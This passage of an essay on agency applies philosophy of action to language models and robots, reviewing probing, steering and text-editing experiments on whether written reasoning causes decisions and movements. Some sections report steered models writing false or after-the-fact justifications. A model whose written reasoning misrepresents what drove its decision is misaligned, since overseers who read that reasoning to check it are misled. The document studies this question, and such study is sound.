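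Steering also reversed many answers, and more often than random pushes of the same size did. The written reasoning then went wrong in different ways. In one case, the model supported its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In another, it correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit but concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Cox and colleagues think cases like the second show that something other than the written reasoning determined the answer. However, they acknowledge that steering may have changed the answer directly, because they kept steering while the model wrote it.

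Cox and colleagues had much less success with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The early probes were considerably weaker on everything except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9. An answer can therefore be easy to read from the activations but hard to change through them. The researchers suggest that reasoning models compute their answers largely in the written text.

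That may be right, but their steering method could also explain the result. GPT-OSS 20B has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their own steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. Their probes could predict its tool calls before the reasoning, and they steered two other reasoning models. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't always make it resistant to steering or prevent an early signal of its decision.

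### A decision that formed during the writing

The best evidence that a model can decide while it writes comes from a task in which the right decision is hard to guess. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow conversations among several people and decide at various points whether to speak or stay silent. A probe can score well just by picking up obvious features of the input, so they compared theirs with a classifier that received only the words of the conversation.

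Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 achieved from the words alone. Its AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and rose to 0.976 only at the end. Another probe, also used before any reasoning, identified which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as a correction or a definition, about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time by guessing. So the network already represented something about the situation before the reasoning, but apparently not yet the decision.

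The high value at the end should be treated with some caution, because by then the model may have written that it should stay silent, and the probe may be detecting that sentence. Mendi and Bent therefore tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7 percent of the decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 percent. The gap of 12.6 percentage points suggests that what the model wrote in the first half had a modest influence on its decision. Much of the change came from disrupting the usual format, which pushed the model towards speaking regardless of the content of the reasoning.

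Mendi and Bent also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to give its decision without reasoning. A probe could predict that version's decision with an AUROC of 0.997 before the model produced any output. The same type of network can thus reach a decision before or during writing, depending on its training. Even the reasoning version showed a modest early signal when they used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones.

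Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report this comparison with the words alone for their probe results. In the Baby Shark example, anyone who reads the request and the list of tools can predict that a sensible model won't call one. Some of the high early values may therefore reflect information about the request that the model uses to decide later. Steering shows that the direction they found affects the decision, but it can't show how much of the early prediction came from a decision already made and how much from a request whose outcome was easy to predict.

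### When a readable answer is not a commitment

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats as established that models encode answers before they write their reasoning. For many tasks, this is a fair reading of the research. But "encode" can mean anything from a slight leaning to a decision that nothing in the written reasoning will change, and a probe may be detecting something else.

Suppose the robot writes, "The bathroom is possible, but the kitchen is more likely." Just before the word "bathroom", the activations must contain what the network needs to produce that word. A probe that finds "bathroom" there could make it seem that the robot has decided to go to the bathroom, when it is only about to write the word.

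In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes at the same positions, one to predict which candidate answer the model would mention next and the other to predict its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, the first probe was right 96.6 percent of the time. The second was right only 22.1 percent of the time, close to the 18.6 percent expected from guessing. The second probe could predict the final answer mainly when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, the probe did no better than guessing, but one token before, it was right 85.7 percent of the time.

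The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions, where the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. Han and colleagues cannot say why, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments. This problem also matters less for probes placed before the reasoning, since the final decision may then be hundreds of tokens away. It is most serious for claims that a model decided at a particular point in the middle of its reasoning.

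A behavioural definition of commitment avoids some of these difficulties. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 1,276 decisions about which way to move. For each decision, the researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 successive points and measured which action the model preferred at each. They define commitment as the earliest measured point after which this preference no longer changes. By this definition, a model that prefers the kitchen at the start, leans towards the bathroom halfway through and returns to the kitchen at the end commits only after the return, although an early probe would have predicted the result correctly. The researchers could find a commitment stated in the text, such as "I will go left", for only 753 of the decisions.

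Even this definition covers only what happened in one piece of reasoning. A preference that never changed might still have changed if the model had found a good reason, as many answers about anachronisms did.

### Recognising a need and acting on it

A model's activations can also contain good grounds for an action it doesn't take. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked four models each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model answered that question wrong even once. Then they offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

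The models' tool use didn't match their need for a tool in 26.5 to 54.0 percent of cases on arithmetic and 30.8 to 41.8 percent on factual questions. Qwen3-8B often used the calculator for problems it could solve without it, while Llama-3.2-3B didn't use it for three quarters of the problems it couldn't solve reliably.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both were often accurate, though need was harder to predict on factual questions. In most of the mismatches they traced between need and action, the first probe correctly predicted whether a tool was necessary, but the model did the opposite. In the late layers, just before the model starts its reply, the probes' directions for need and action were nearly perpendicular, which means moving the activations along one hardly changes the reading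 on the other. Steering along the action direction corrected between 66 and 100 percent of the mismatched decisions.

"Knowing" may be too strong a word for what Cheng and colleagues call a knowing-doing gap. A long sum is more likely to need a calculator than a short one, so a probe could predict the need from activations that merely represent the sum's length. Cheng and colleagues accept that their evidence about the need is only correlational, since they had no output that would show whether steering had changed it. Still, the activations contained information that the model had not been using as well as it could. When they let the first probe determine whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator, the mismatch on new problems fell from 42 to 9 percent.

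In the sponge robot, a similar gap could mean that the network represents the kitchen as the better place to look while something else sends the robot to the bathroom. The decision would still come before the text, but it would not come from comparing the two rooms. The state that represents the better room would lack control by difference-making, even though a probe could read that state perfectly.

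In a further test, the models had to write "yes" or "no" to say whether a tool was necessary before they dealt with the question. This changed up to 49 percent of their decisions about whether to call the tool. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B then acted in line with its written answer about 98 percent of the time. Writing the answer seems to have committed the model to an action, even though the answer was a poor guide to whether it needed the calculator.

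### Deciding first and giving reasons later

A decision that exists before the written reasoning could still be the model's choice. McCarthy's standard for choice requires a mechanism that works out several possible actions and their consequences and then selects one. A network could do this in its layers before it produces a word, in which case the choice would not depend on the text. An early decision would not be a choice if choosing means weighing reasons and a language model weighs reasons only in its written text, but the second premise is doubtful because the weighing could also happen in the layers.

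But a reflex would also come before the written reasoning. If training had only linked the word "sponge" to the kitchen, a probe could predict the drive there just as well. To tell a decision from a reflex, an experimenter could repeat the bathtub test and check whether, before the robot writes anything, the probe's prediction switches to the bathroom when the robot is told where the sponge is but not when it is told the bathtub's colour.

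The reasons a model writes after an early decision can also be true. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play "Baby Shark" because it had no tool for playing music. That was correct, and the same fact may well have produced the early signal. Davidson requires that a reason cause the action, but not that anyone put it into words first. The steered reply instead justified the call by treating the volume tool as a way to play the song, an idea the model rejected without steering. Steering shows that a model can write such excuses, but not how often it does so without interference.

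People give reasons after deciding, too. Someone may know within a minute of entering a flat that she wants to rent it, and only work out on the way home what to tell her partner. We would still say she chose the flat. She may invent some of her reasons, as Wallis suspects he does when he explains his actions in the kitchen, but reasoning after the decision can still affect what she does. If she realises while talking to her partner that the flat is too far from work, she can change her mind before signing the lease.

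This suggests that it is more useful to ask whether the reasoning could still have changed the decision than which came first. In the models that Cox and colleagues tested, it often could, at least when the reasoning supported a different answer. But the reasoning that changed their answers was wrong, so being open to revision was not entirely a strength. A good chooser would revise an early decision when given good reasons and keep it when given bad ones, and none of these experiments shows that a model does both reliably.

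### From tool calls to a robot's commands

These experiments used text, tool calls or simple choices of direction, and none probed or steered a physical robot. The results apply most directly to robots that run in a command loop, such as the sponge robot, because these move by calling tools. An engineer could use the same kind of probe to look for "kitchen" in the activations before the model writes its first line of reasoning.

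Most of the experiments, however, involved a single decision between two options. An errand takes many decisions, and the robot may have to pick one of several rooms. Even if the network has settled on the kitchen while the robot is still in the hallway, it has not yet received the message that the kitchen contains no sponge or that the bathroom door is closed. Each such message is a new input that can change what the robot does next. The network could therefore commit early to the first step and still be flexible over the errand as a whole.

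Some vision-language-action models write a scene description, a plan or the next subtask before moving. According to *TacitVLA* (2026), these models have outperformed ones that go straight from images to movements. The advantage might come from training on such text rather than from writing it before each movement, and some developers now train their models on reasoning text but don't have them write it while the robot is running. If the robot moves just as well when the model skips this step, the network can determine the movement without written reasoning.

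The text can also serve as a memory for later steps. *TacitVLA* points out that, in that case, the network can write it while the robot is already moving. A note such as "no sponge on the counter" would then come too late to affect the current movement but could still keep the robot from searching the same counter again. To find out whether a robot's text has such effects, experimenters have to edit it and watch what the robot does.

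## Whether the written plan moves the robot

An engineer can apply the test for control to the sponge robot's written plan to find out whether the plan affects where the robot goes. She changes "I will try the kitchen" to "I will try the bathroom", keeps the request, the camera image and the network the same, and sees whether the robot drives somewhere else.

In a command loop, part of this test has a predictable result, because the command is text and the driving program moves the robot wherever the command specifies. Vision-language-action models are harder to predict. Such a network may receive a camera image, a person's instruction and its own written reasoning, and any of the three could determine the movement. Training doesn't guarantee that the reasoning affects the movement, because a network that can reproduce the recorded movements from the image alone does well in training even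 without using its reasoning.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, state a strict version of the test for self-driving cars. They ask for the probability

*p*(movement | do(text = new text), image)

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the text instead of letting the network write it. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car's planned path must turn right, and nothing else in the network may bring back the old path. This standard makes the text the only route from what the camera shows to the movement. Control by difference-making requires less, since a text can make a difference even if the image and the instruction also influence the movement.

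The size of the difference can be measured too. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, use the formula

*c* = log *p*(decision | image, instruction, text) − log *p*(decision | image, instruction, filler)

where the decision is the correct one and the filler has as many tokens as the text, so that length alone cannot explain a difference. Suppose the network gives the correct turn a probability of 0.8 with its own text and 0.2 with filler. Then *c* is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A value near zero means that the network barely uses the text, and a negative value means that the text makes the correct decision less likely.

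### A wrong instruction and a right plan

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful of these experiments. It used DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning as plain text and then outputs ten movements at a time. The model controlled a simulated arm in LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tabletop tasks such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the plate. All ten tasks use the same scene and objects, so the camera image does not show which task the person wants done.

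The researchers needed an edit that would work on both the instruction and the reasoning. They replaced the name of each object with the name of another one, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". By applying this swap to one text, both or neither, they created four conditions:

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---:|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
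| Correct | Written from the correct instruction, then swapped | 76.5% |
| Swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Success always meant completing the original task. Each condition had 600 episodes, 60 per task. The software always took the most probable token, and repeated runs gave identical results, so the differences cannot come from random sampling.

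The main comparison is between the last two rows. The instruction was equally wrong in both, and the arm and the objects started in the same positions. To produce the text for the last row, Trinh and colleagues gave the model the correct instruction and the current image, kept the reasoning it wrote, and discarded its movements. They then ran the model again with the wrong instruction and the reasoning they had kept. They repeated this for every chunk of movements, so the original goal could affect the arm's movements only through the reasoning.

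The correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. If the reasoning made no difference and success on each task were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would rise in only about one of 1,024 experiments. The gains varied widely. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3 to 90.0 percent, but success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from zero to 10.0 percent.

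Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues recorded a prediction that the reasoning, not the instruction, would determine which object the arm went for. They therefore expected success to be 5 to 15 points below the 97.3 percent of the unedited runs. The actual gap was 38.0 points, and they report that this falsifies their prediction. The gain of 47.8 points reversed a little over half of the drop caused by the wrong instruction. Without the recorded prediction, that gain could easily have been presented as evidence that the reasoning almost entirely determines which object the arm goes for.

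### Why the gap remained

The remaining 38 points do not measure the influence of the instruction alone. Two texts that name different objects may disrupt the network in a way that neither would alone. Inserting the reasoning also doubled the markers at the beginning and end of the text, which may have had an effect. Trinh and colleagues compared the inserted and normal versions at a single moment and found only a small change in the arm's first movement, but they did not measure how the markers affected success over whole episodes. Still, the doubled markers contain no information about stoves or bowls, so they cannot explain why the arm returned to the original task.

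The gain of 47.8 points also has more than one possible explanation. The edit both removed wrong text and supplied correct text, and separating the two effects would require another condition with no reasoning at all. Most of the objects named in the swap list were also missing from the scene. If the wrong instruction names a carton of milk and there is none, the arm has nothing to reach for. The reasoning might have less influence if the wrong instruction named something on the table.

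The second row of the table suggests that this matters. When the instruction was correct but the reasoning was swapped, success fell by 20.8 points, to 76.5 percent. Trinh and colleagues looked at recordings of five such episodes in which the task was to turn on the stove. In three, the reasoning named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was there, and the arm turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was there, and the arm moved toward it. In one of those two, the reasoning was that the knob on the cream cheese needed turning. Five episodes of one task are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the idea that a wrong plan redirects the arm when it names something within reach.

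The cream cheese example also makes it doubtful that the arm was following a plan in the full sense. Cream cheese has no knob, and a person who read this text would probably stop and ask what it meant. The network may have responded mainly to the object's name and ignored the rest of the sentence.

### Changing the text on other systems

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier experiment with a physical arm, reported in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a vision-language-action model so that, before each movement, it wrote a plan, the current subtask, a simple motion such as "move left", and the positions of the gripper and the objects. This lengthened the output from seven tokens to about 350. To save time, the researchers could keep the same written plan while the arm made several movements.

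Trinh and colleagues also tested whether people could correct the arm by correcting its text. They report that rewriting the reasoning once per attempt, based on human feedback, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 percent. The gain is about the same as in the simulated experiment, but the two are not directly comparable, because here the instruction was right from the start and the model had made the mistake itself. The person could also supply knowledge that the network lacked, such as which object to pick up. But the correction affected the arm's movements through the text, so the experiment is good evidence that a written plan can influence a real arm.

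Models differ in whether they follow their written reasoning or their instructions when the two conflict. Trinh and colleagues describe TRAP, a study by another group that paired reasoning texts with instructions for different tasks. In that study, GraspVLA completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2 percent of trials and never completed the instructed task. DeepThinkVLA, given a correct instruction and wrong reasoning, still followed the instruction in about three quarters of the episodes. We therefore cannot infer from one model's behaviour that robots' written reasoning generally controls what they do.

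Incorrect reasoning text can also make a driving model's commands much less accurate. When Lin and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version but kept the image and the network the same, its F1 score for navigation commands fell from 72.14 to 11.84 percent. F1 combines the share of the model's commands that were correct with the share of the correct commands that it gave. The score here rates predicted commands, not the driving of an actual car.

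They then trained models to output the decision first and the explanation afterwards. These models generate their output in sequence, so the explanation can't affect the decision. They performed better than the models that reasoned first, both in driving and in handling objects. Lin and colleagues found that reasoning first helped weaker models but made little difference to stronger ones or made them worse.

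Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is complicated because the two groups of models differ in their training as well as in the order of their output. But it follows from the design alone that two robots could write the same sentence and make the same movement, even though the sentence helped cause the movement in one robot and could not have done so in the other. Someone with only the sentence and a video of the movement could not tell which robot was which.

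### Plans that the arm does not carry out

A written plan can be correct while the arm does something else. In *Do What You Say* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues trained a version of π0 to write what it had done, what remained and what it would do next. On familiar simulated tasks its plans were correct every time, so most of the failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

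A plan can still influence the robot's movements when the robot fails to carry it out. A golfer who aims at the hole and misses still hit the ball because she was aiming at the hole. The mismatch does show that the network can write a good plan without being able to follow it reliably. Training partly explains this, since it rewards the network for reproducing the recorded text and for reproducing the recorded movements, but doesn't check whether the movements achieve what the text says.

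Wu and colleagues added such a check while the robot was running. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The network writes the next step of its plan.
2. It produces up to ten different series of movements for that step.
3. A simulator works out where each series would lead.
4. A separate model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the written step and accepts or rejects it.
5. The arm carries out the first series that GPT-4o accepts.

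If each series independently had a 30 percent chance of fulfilling the plan, the chance that at least one of ten would do so would be 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97 percent. A perfect check could therefore make a mediocre controller reliable. In experiments, SEAL succeeded on 94 to 97 percent of familiar tasks, and on new combinations of those tasks it improved on the other methods by up to 15 percent. But checking cannot help when all ten series would fail, and SEAL succeeded only 45 percent of the time after changes to the background and the camera's position.

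In SEAL, the plan is also more clearly a cause of the robot's movements. GPT-4o accepts one series of movements for "pick up the soup" and would accept a different one if the text said "pick up the butter". The complete system comes close to McCarthy's standard for choice, because it produces several options, works out their consequences and selects one. However, it depends on a simulator that can run exact copies of the scene ahead of time. Wu and colleagues tested it only in simulation and suggest that a physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them.

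A driving study also provides evidence that a model's written reasoning is only loosely connected to the movement it plans. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that writes a justification before it outputs a path. One version had been trained further with reinforcement learning. A person rated the two versions' justifications for 200 recorded scenes, and the researchers measured how far each planned path was from the one an expert driver had taken.

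The additional training improved the sideways accuracy of the paths most reliably when the text had also improved. But paths often got better when the text stayed much the same, and sometimes even when the rater preferred the earlier version's text. Foutter and colleagues conclude that the connection between the quality of the reasoning and the quality of the path is weak and inconclusive.

This is weaker evidence that the text doesn't guide the path than an edit to the text could provide. A driver who gets better at steering follows the same directions more accurately, so the path could improve with unchanged text even if the network relies heavily on that text. The cases in which the text got worse are harder to explain this way, but there the network may have used only the good part of the text. The ratings came from one person, and nobody edited the text, so they cannot show what path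 the robot would have taken with different text.

### When the scene gives the task away

Robots can also appear to follow an instruction that they don't need. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a simulated humanoid robot without giving it any instructions. It succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts on 24 kitchen and tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for a model that received instructions in training and testing. The training scenes closely resembled the test scenes, and each usually belonged to one task. A network could therefore learn to put the can in the drawer when the scene contained a can and an open drawer, without being told to.

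Information theory makes this precise:

*I*(instruction; movement | image) ≤ *H*(instruction | image)

The left-hand side is how much the movement and the instruction reveal about each other beyond what the image reveals. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If each scene has only one task, that uncertainty is zero, so the instruction cannot add anything. If a scene has ten equally likely tasks, the uncertainty is the base-2 logarithm of 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the instruction can make a large difference.

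Results on the four parts of LIBERO fit this well. Lian and colleagues trained one model with instructions and one without, and tested both:

| Part of LIBERO | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so the scene doesn't show which task the robot should do. Without instructions, the model did about as well there as a robot that performs the same one of the ten tasks every time. Trinh and colleagues chose LIBERO-Goal for their main experiment because its tasks share a scene. When they swapped objects in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning on all four parts of LIBERO, performance fell by 19.3 points on Goal but only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others.

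High scores on Object or Spatial are therefore no evidence of whether a robot uses its instructions. The model that managed without instructions had never received any in training. A model trained with them might rely on them even where the image would be enough, just as a driver who knows the way may still follow the directions on her phone.

To find out whether a network relies on the words or the scene, an experimenter has to make them disagree. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. A model that had learned to recognise the task by the camera angle would now do the wrong one. Some models often made this error, but SmolVLA, one of the smaller ones, never did, although all had learned from the same recordings. SmolVLA became highly prone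 to the error when the researchers replaced the part that processes images and language with the one π0 uses.

In the networks' early layers, the image pulled the movement towards the wrong task, and in SmolVLA the instruction corrected this in later layers. How much an instruction affects a robot's movement therefore depends on the robot's network and its training data. It also depends on the test. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked SmolVLA for a different object in an unchanged simulated scene, and it still went to the place it had learned for that scene.

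### Learned routines as hidden scripts

When words do influence a robot, they may only call up a movement it has practised. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked a simulated arm run by the model π0.5 to put a plate on a cabinet. In training, the arm had put a bowl there, and it skilfully put the bowl there again instead of the plate.

Chen and colleagues ran 381 such tests, changing the instruction, the scene or both, and people compared the arm's movements with those it had learned. In 69 percent of the tests, the arm performed the task it had learned for that scene, another task from its training, or a mixture. In 27 percent, it did what the changed situation required or came close. It moved without a recognisable aim in only 4 percent. A second model, GR00T-N1.7, fell back on familiar behaviour in 73 percent of the tests. The tests were designed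 to expose this problem, so the figures do not show how often such robots fail in normal use.

The researchers describe the extreme case as a lookup. Such a policy would compare the instruction with every instruction from its training and select the closest one:

*k*(instruction) = the *j* that minimises *d*(instruction, training instruction *j*)

Here *d* is the distance between the network's representations of the two instructions. The robot then carries out the movement that goes with number *k*. If "put the plate on the cabinet" is closest to "put the bowl on the cabinet", the robot puts the bowl on the cabinet. A change of wording can also make the robot do a quite different task, so a robot that responds to every change in its instructions may still not be following them.

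Chen and colleagues looked for this selection inside π0.5. For 45 runs in which the arm had performed some other task from its training, they computed the network's internal state for each of the ten training instructions, using the same image. In 34 of these runs, the state for the changed instruction was closest to the state for the task that the arm went on to perform. Comparing the words alone identified the right task in only 22 runs, so the network's selection involved more than counting shared words.

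They also replaced the internal state while the arm was moving, much as experimenters steered text decisions by changing activations. With the state from another task, the arm ended up nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 with the original state. But it never completed the other task. The replacement state contained an old image as well as an instruction, so the arm no longer had a current view of the scene.

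A robot that picks among learned routines is not running a script in the strict sense, because its movements respond to what happens along the way. When Chen and colleagues moved an object by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. A welding arm with stored joint angles would have missed it. In nine further tests, the researchers swapped two objects and then shifted them. The arm adjusted to the shift every time, but it reached for the wrong object, the one now in the named object's usual place.

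The selection itself is closer to a script. A jukebox plays a different song for each button, but nobody would say that it chooses the music. If a robot selects a routine only because the instruction resembles an old one, what the routine would achieve in the present scene doesn't affect the selection. By McCarthy's standard, that is not a choice, even if the robot has a hundred routines and carries out each one flexibly.

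A system that relies on routines can still make choices, though. A cook who makes dinner from six familiar recipes is choosing when she skips the omelette because there are no eggs. Similarly, a system chooses if a routine's likely result in the present situation affects which one it selects. People sometimes fail to do this, as when someone sets out for a friend's house and absent-mindedly drives to work. We call this a slip because she meant to go somewhere else and would have turned around had she noticed.

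Written plans may help robots combine routines in new ways. Wu and colleagues trained their models on tasks such as putting two objects in a basket, then tested them on pairs that had never occurred together. With more training data, the model that wrote plans improved substantially, while the model without them stayed at around 15 percent success. This is perhaps because the plan breaks an unfamiliar request into familiar steps, each of which can trigger a learned routine. The robot would still use learned movements, but no stored sequence would match the whole errand. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, similarly produced new plans from a fixed list of operators, but it checked the expected result of each step.

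### The right movement by the wrong route

Even if the text causes the movement it describes, it may do so in the wrong way. Davidson's climber wants to drop the man on his rope, but he loses his hold only because the wish unnerves him. One sign that something is wrong is that the details of his wish did not affect the details of the movement. If he had intended to lower the man slowly to a ledge, and this had unnerved him just as much, his hands would have opened in the same way.

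Something similar could happen in an arm that picks up a sponge after writing "pick up the sponge". Suppose that in training the sponge was always by the tap and the mug by the kettle. Here are three ways in which the text could lead to the right movement, and what would happen under two changes:

| How the text leads to the movement | "Sponge" becomes "mug" in the text | Someone moves the sponge |
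|---|---|---|
| Any text starts the same movement | The arm reaches for the tap | The arm reaches for the tap |
| The word calls up a learned place | The arm reaches for the kettle | The arm reaches for the tap |
| The word directs the arm to an object in the camera image | The arm reaches for the mug | The arm reaches for the sponge |

On an ordinary day, all three arms pick up the sponge. The arm in the first row is most like the climber because the meaning of the text doesn't affect what it does, and editing the text reveals this. The arm in the second row passes that test because the mug really is by the kettle, so we have to move an object to find the fault. The experiment on DeepThinkVLA changed names without moving any objects, so it provides evidence against the first possibility but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

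In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested six models in simulation. They swapped the positions of the object named in the instruction and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models almost always sent the gripper to the named object's old place, where it closed on whatever was there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but sometimes reached the named object in its new place.

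The researchers traced this to two routes by which the instruction affects π0.5's movements. In the first, the part of the network that processes the image uses the instruction to locate the object, and the part that produces movements uses the result. In the second, the instruction affects the movements directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn in 200 episodes with moved objects. The arm reached the object in 29 episodes with neither route blocked, in none with the image route blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked. The instruction was thus directing the arm to the object's current place through the image route and to its old place through the direct route, which usually had the stronger effect.

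When the objects were in their usual places, the arm still reached them in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so the route through the image was enough by itself. Both routes led to the same spot. We therefore cannot tell from a successful reach in a familiar scene which route was responsible, or whether the arm would have gone to the same spot if the object had been missing.

Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the effect of the route through the image and cancelled the effect of the direct route while the network was producing movements, without retraining it. On one set of moved objects, this raised the share of episodes in which the arm reached the right object from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6 to 40.8 percent.

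I don't think reaching for a remembered place makes a movement deviant in Davidson's sense. Someone who finds the light switch in the dark turns on the light intentionally, although she can't see the switch. She can rely on her memory because the switch has always been there. But π0.5's network had located the moved object, and the arm still went to the old place. This is more like reaching for a bare patch of wall when the switch is in plain view.

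A successful reach by the direct route falls between the two. Unlike the climber's thought, the word "sponge" matters to the movement, so the movement has something to do with what the text means. But the sponge itself doesn't affect where the arm goes, so if the sponge is by the tap, the arm gets it partly by luck. In List's terms, the goal would not produce the right movement in similar circumstances.

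People gave the instructions in this experiment, and the models did not write any reasoning first. A robot's own text could also take either route. An experimenter could test which one it takes by editing the text and moving the object in the same series of runs, using filler of equal length to control for the presence of words.

### Simulated and physical arms

Most of these experiments took place in simulation, where a program can check success exactly and start hundreds of episodes from the same positions. This helps when an experiment depends on changing one thing and keeping everything else fixed. But simulation also limits the results, since simulated camera images contain no unexpected glare. Trinh and colleagues say nobody has measured whether their effects would be as large on a physical robot.

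Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in a physical arm, a UR5e. A model trained on 400 demonstrations with the objects always in the same layout succeeded in all 40 trials with that layout, but in only 3 of 40 with the objects in new positions. A second model had the same number of demonstrations spread over four layouts, so that the same instruction required different movements. It succeeded in 30 of 40 trials with new positions. When the researchers also trained the model on matching pairs of demonstrations together, it succeeded in 35 of 40 trials with new positions and 37 of 40 in the familiar layout.

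The first model's arm would probably have missed the object in the new layout even if a person had written a flawless plan for it, though the model's earlier perfect score would have looked like proof that it could identify what to pick up. The other two models had no more practice, but they were trained on examples in which the words alone were not enough to find the object.

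## Whether the system guides what it started

A written plan can start the sponge robot's drive to the kitchen without influencing anything that happens afterwards. The robot may then come to a closed door or lose the sponge on the way back. Some philosophers think that what a system does at such moments matters more than how its movement began.

### The driver who coasts downhill

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it. His best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill, moved only by gravity. If the driver is happy with the car's speed and direction, he may never touch the wheel or brakes. Frankfurt still thinks the driver is guiding the car, because he is ready to intervene and could do so more or less effectively.

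The robot with the weak battery rolled down a sloping hallway when its brake released. It had no power to steer or stop, so it did not guide its movement. A robot with a full battery might let itself roll down the same slope to save power, ready to brake if a cat ran out. Both robots could follow the same path, but on Frankfurt's account only the second robot's roll could be an action.

Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, uses this idea against the causal theory of action. He argues that cases like Davidson's climber are puzzling because the climber has lost control of his hands, and that a theory based only on what caused a movement leaves out control. Many defenders of the causal theory reply that the right sort of intention also guides and sustains the movement. We can use guidance as a test without settling this dispute. If Frankfurt is right, what the robot does when the kitchen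 door is closed matters more than whether the network had settled on the kitchen before it produced any text.

Not every correction counts as the agent's guidance. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen to compensate. Carter explains that Frankfurt does not consider this an action, because the person does not guide it. But guidance doesn't require language or elaborate thought, since Frankfurt counts a spider running across its web as acting.

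Guidance is a readiness to intervene, so an errand on which nothing goes wrong provides little evidence of it. To test for it, an experimenter has to cause a problem or wait for one.

### What an intention commits an agent to

To correct a movement, an agent needs something to correct it towards. Davidson at first thought that an intention was just a desire and a matching belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action now widely reject this view, largely because of the role intentions play in planning. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, did much to describe this role. Intending to do something, unlike merely wanting to, normally settles the question of whether to do it. If you intend to go to the library this afternoon, you don't normally keep reconsidering whether to go.

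Plans also shape further thinking by raising questions about means and ruling out some of the answers (Bratman 2017, *Rational Planning Agency*). Someone who plans to fly home on Sunday evening has to work out how to get to the airport and can't accept a dinner invitation for the same time. She may still change her mind, but for Bratman this takes a special reason, according to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of his later essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Bratman also helped design an AI architecture that ignores options that conflict with the current plan, except the few important enough to override this filter. For example, smoke in the kitchen should get a robot's attention even while the robot is looking for a sponge.

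In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) formalized these ideas for artificial agents by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. In the simplest version, the agent keeps the goal until it believes it has achieved it or never can. A more relaxed version also lets the agent stop when its reason for having the goal disappears, for example because the person who wanted the sponge has gone home.

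An experimenter could test for guidance and commitment by interfering with the sponge robot's errand:

| What the experimenter does | What a robot that guides its errand should do | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knocks the sponge off the robot's tray | Notice the loss and recover the sponge or ask for help | Deliver an empty tray |
| Locks the kitchen door | Try another room or ask someone to unlock the door | Keep driving at the door, or give up at once |
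| Gives the person a sponge and tells the robot | Stop searching | Keep searching |
| Asks it to take a mug to the garage on the way | Deliver the sponge first, or point out the conflict | Take the mug and never return to the sponge |

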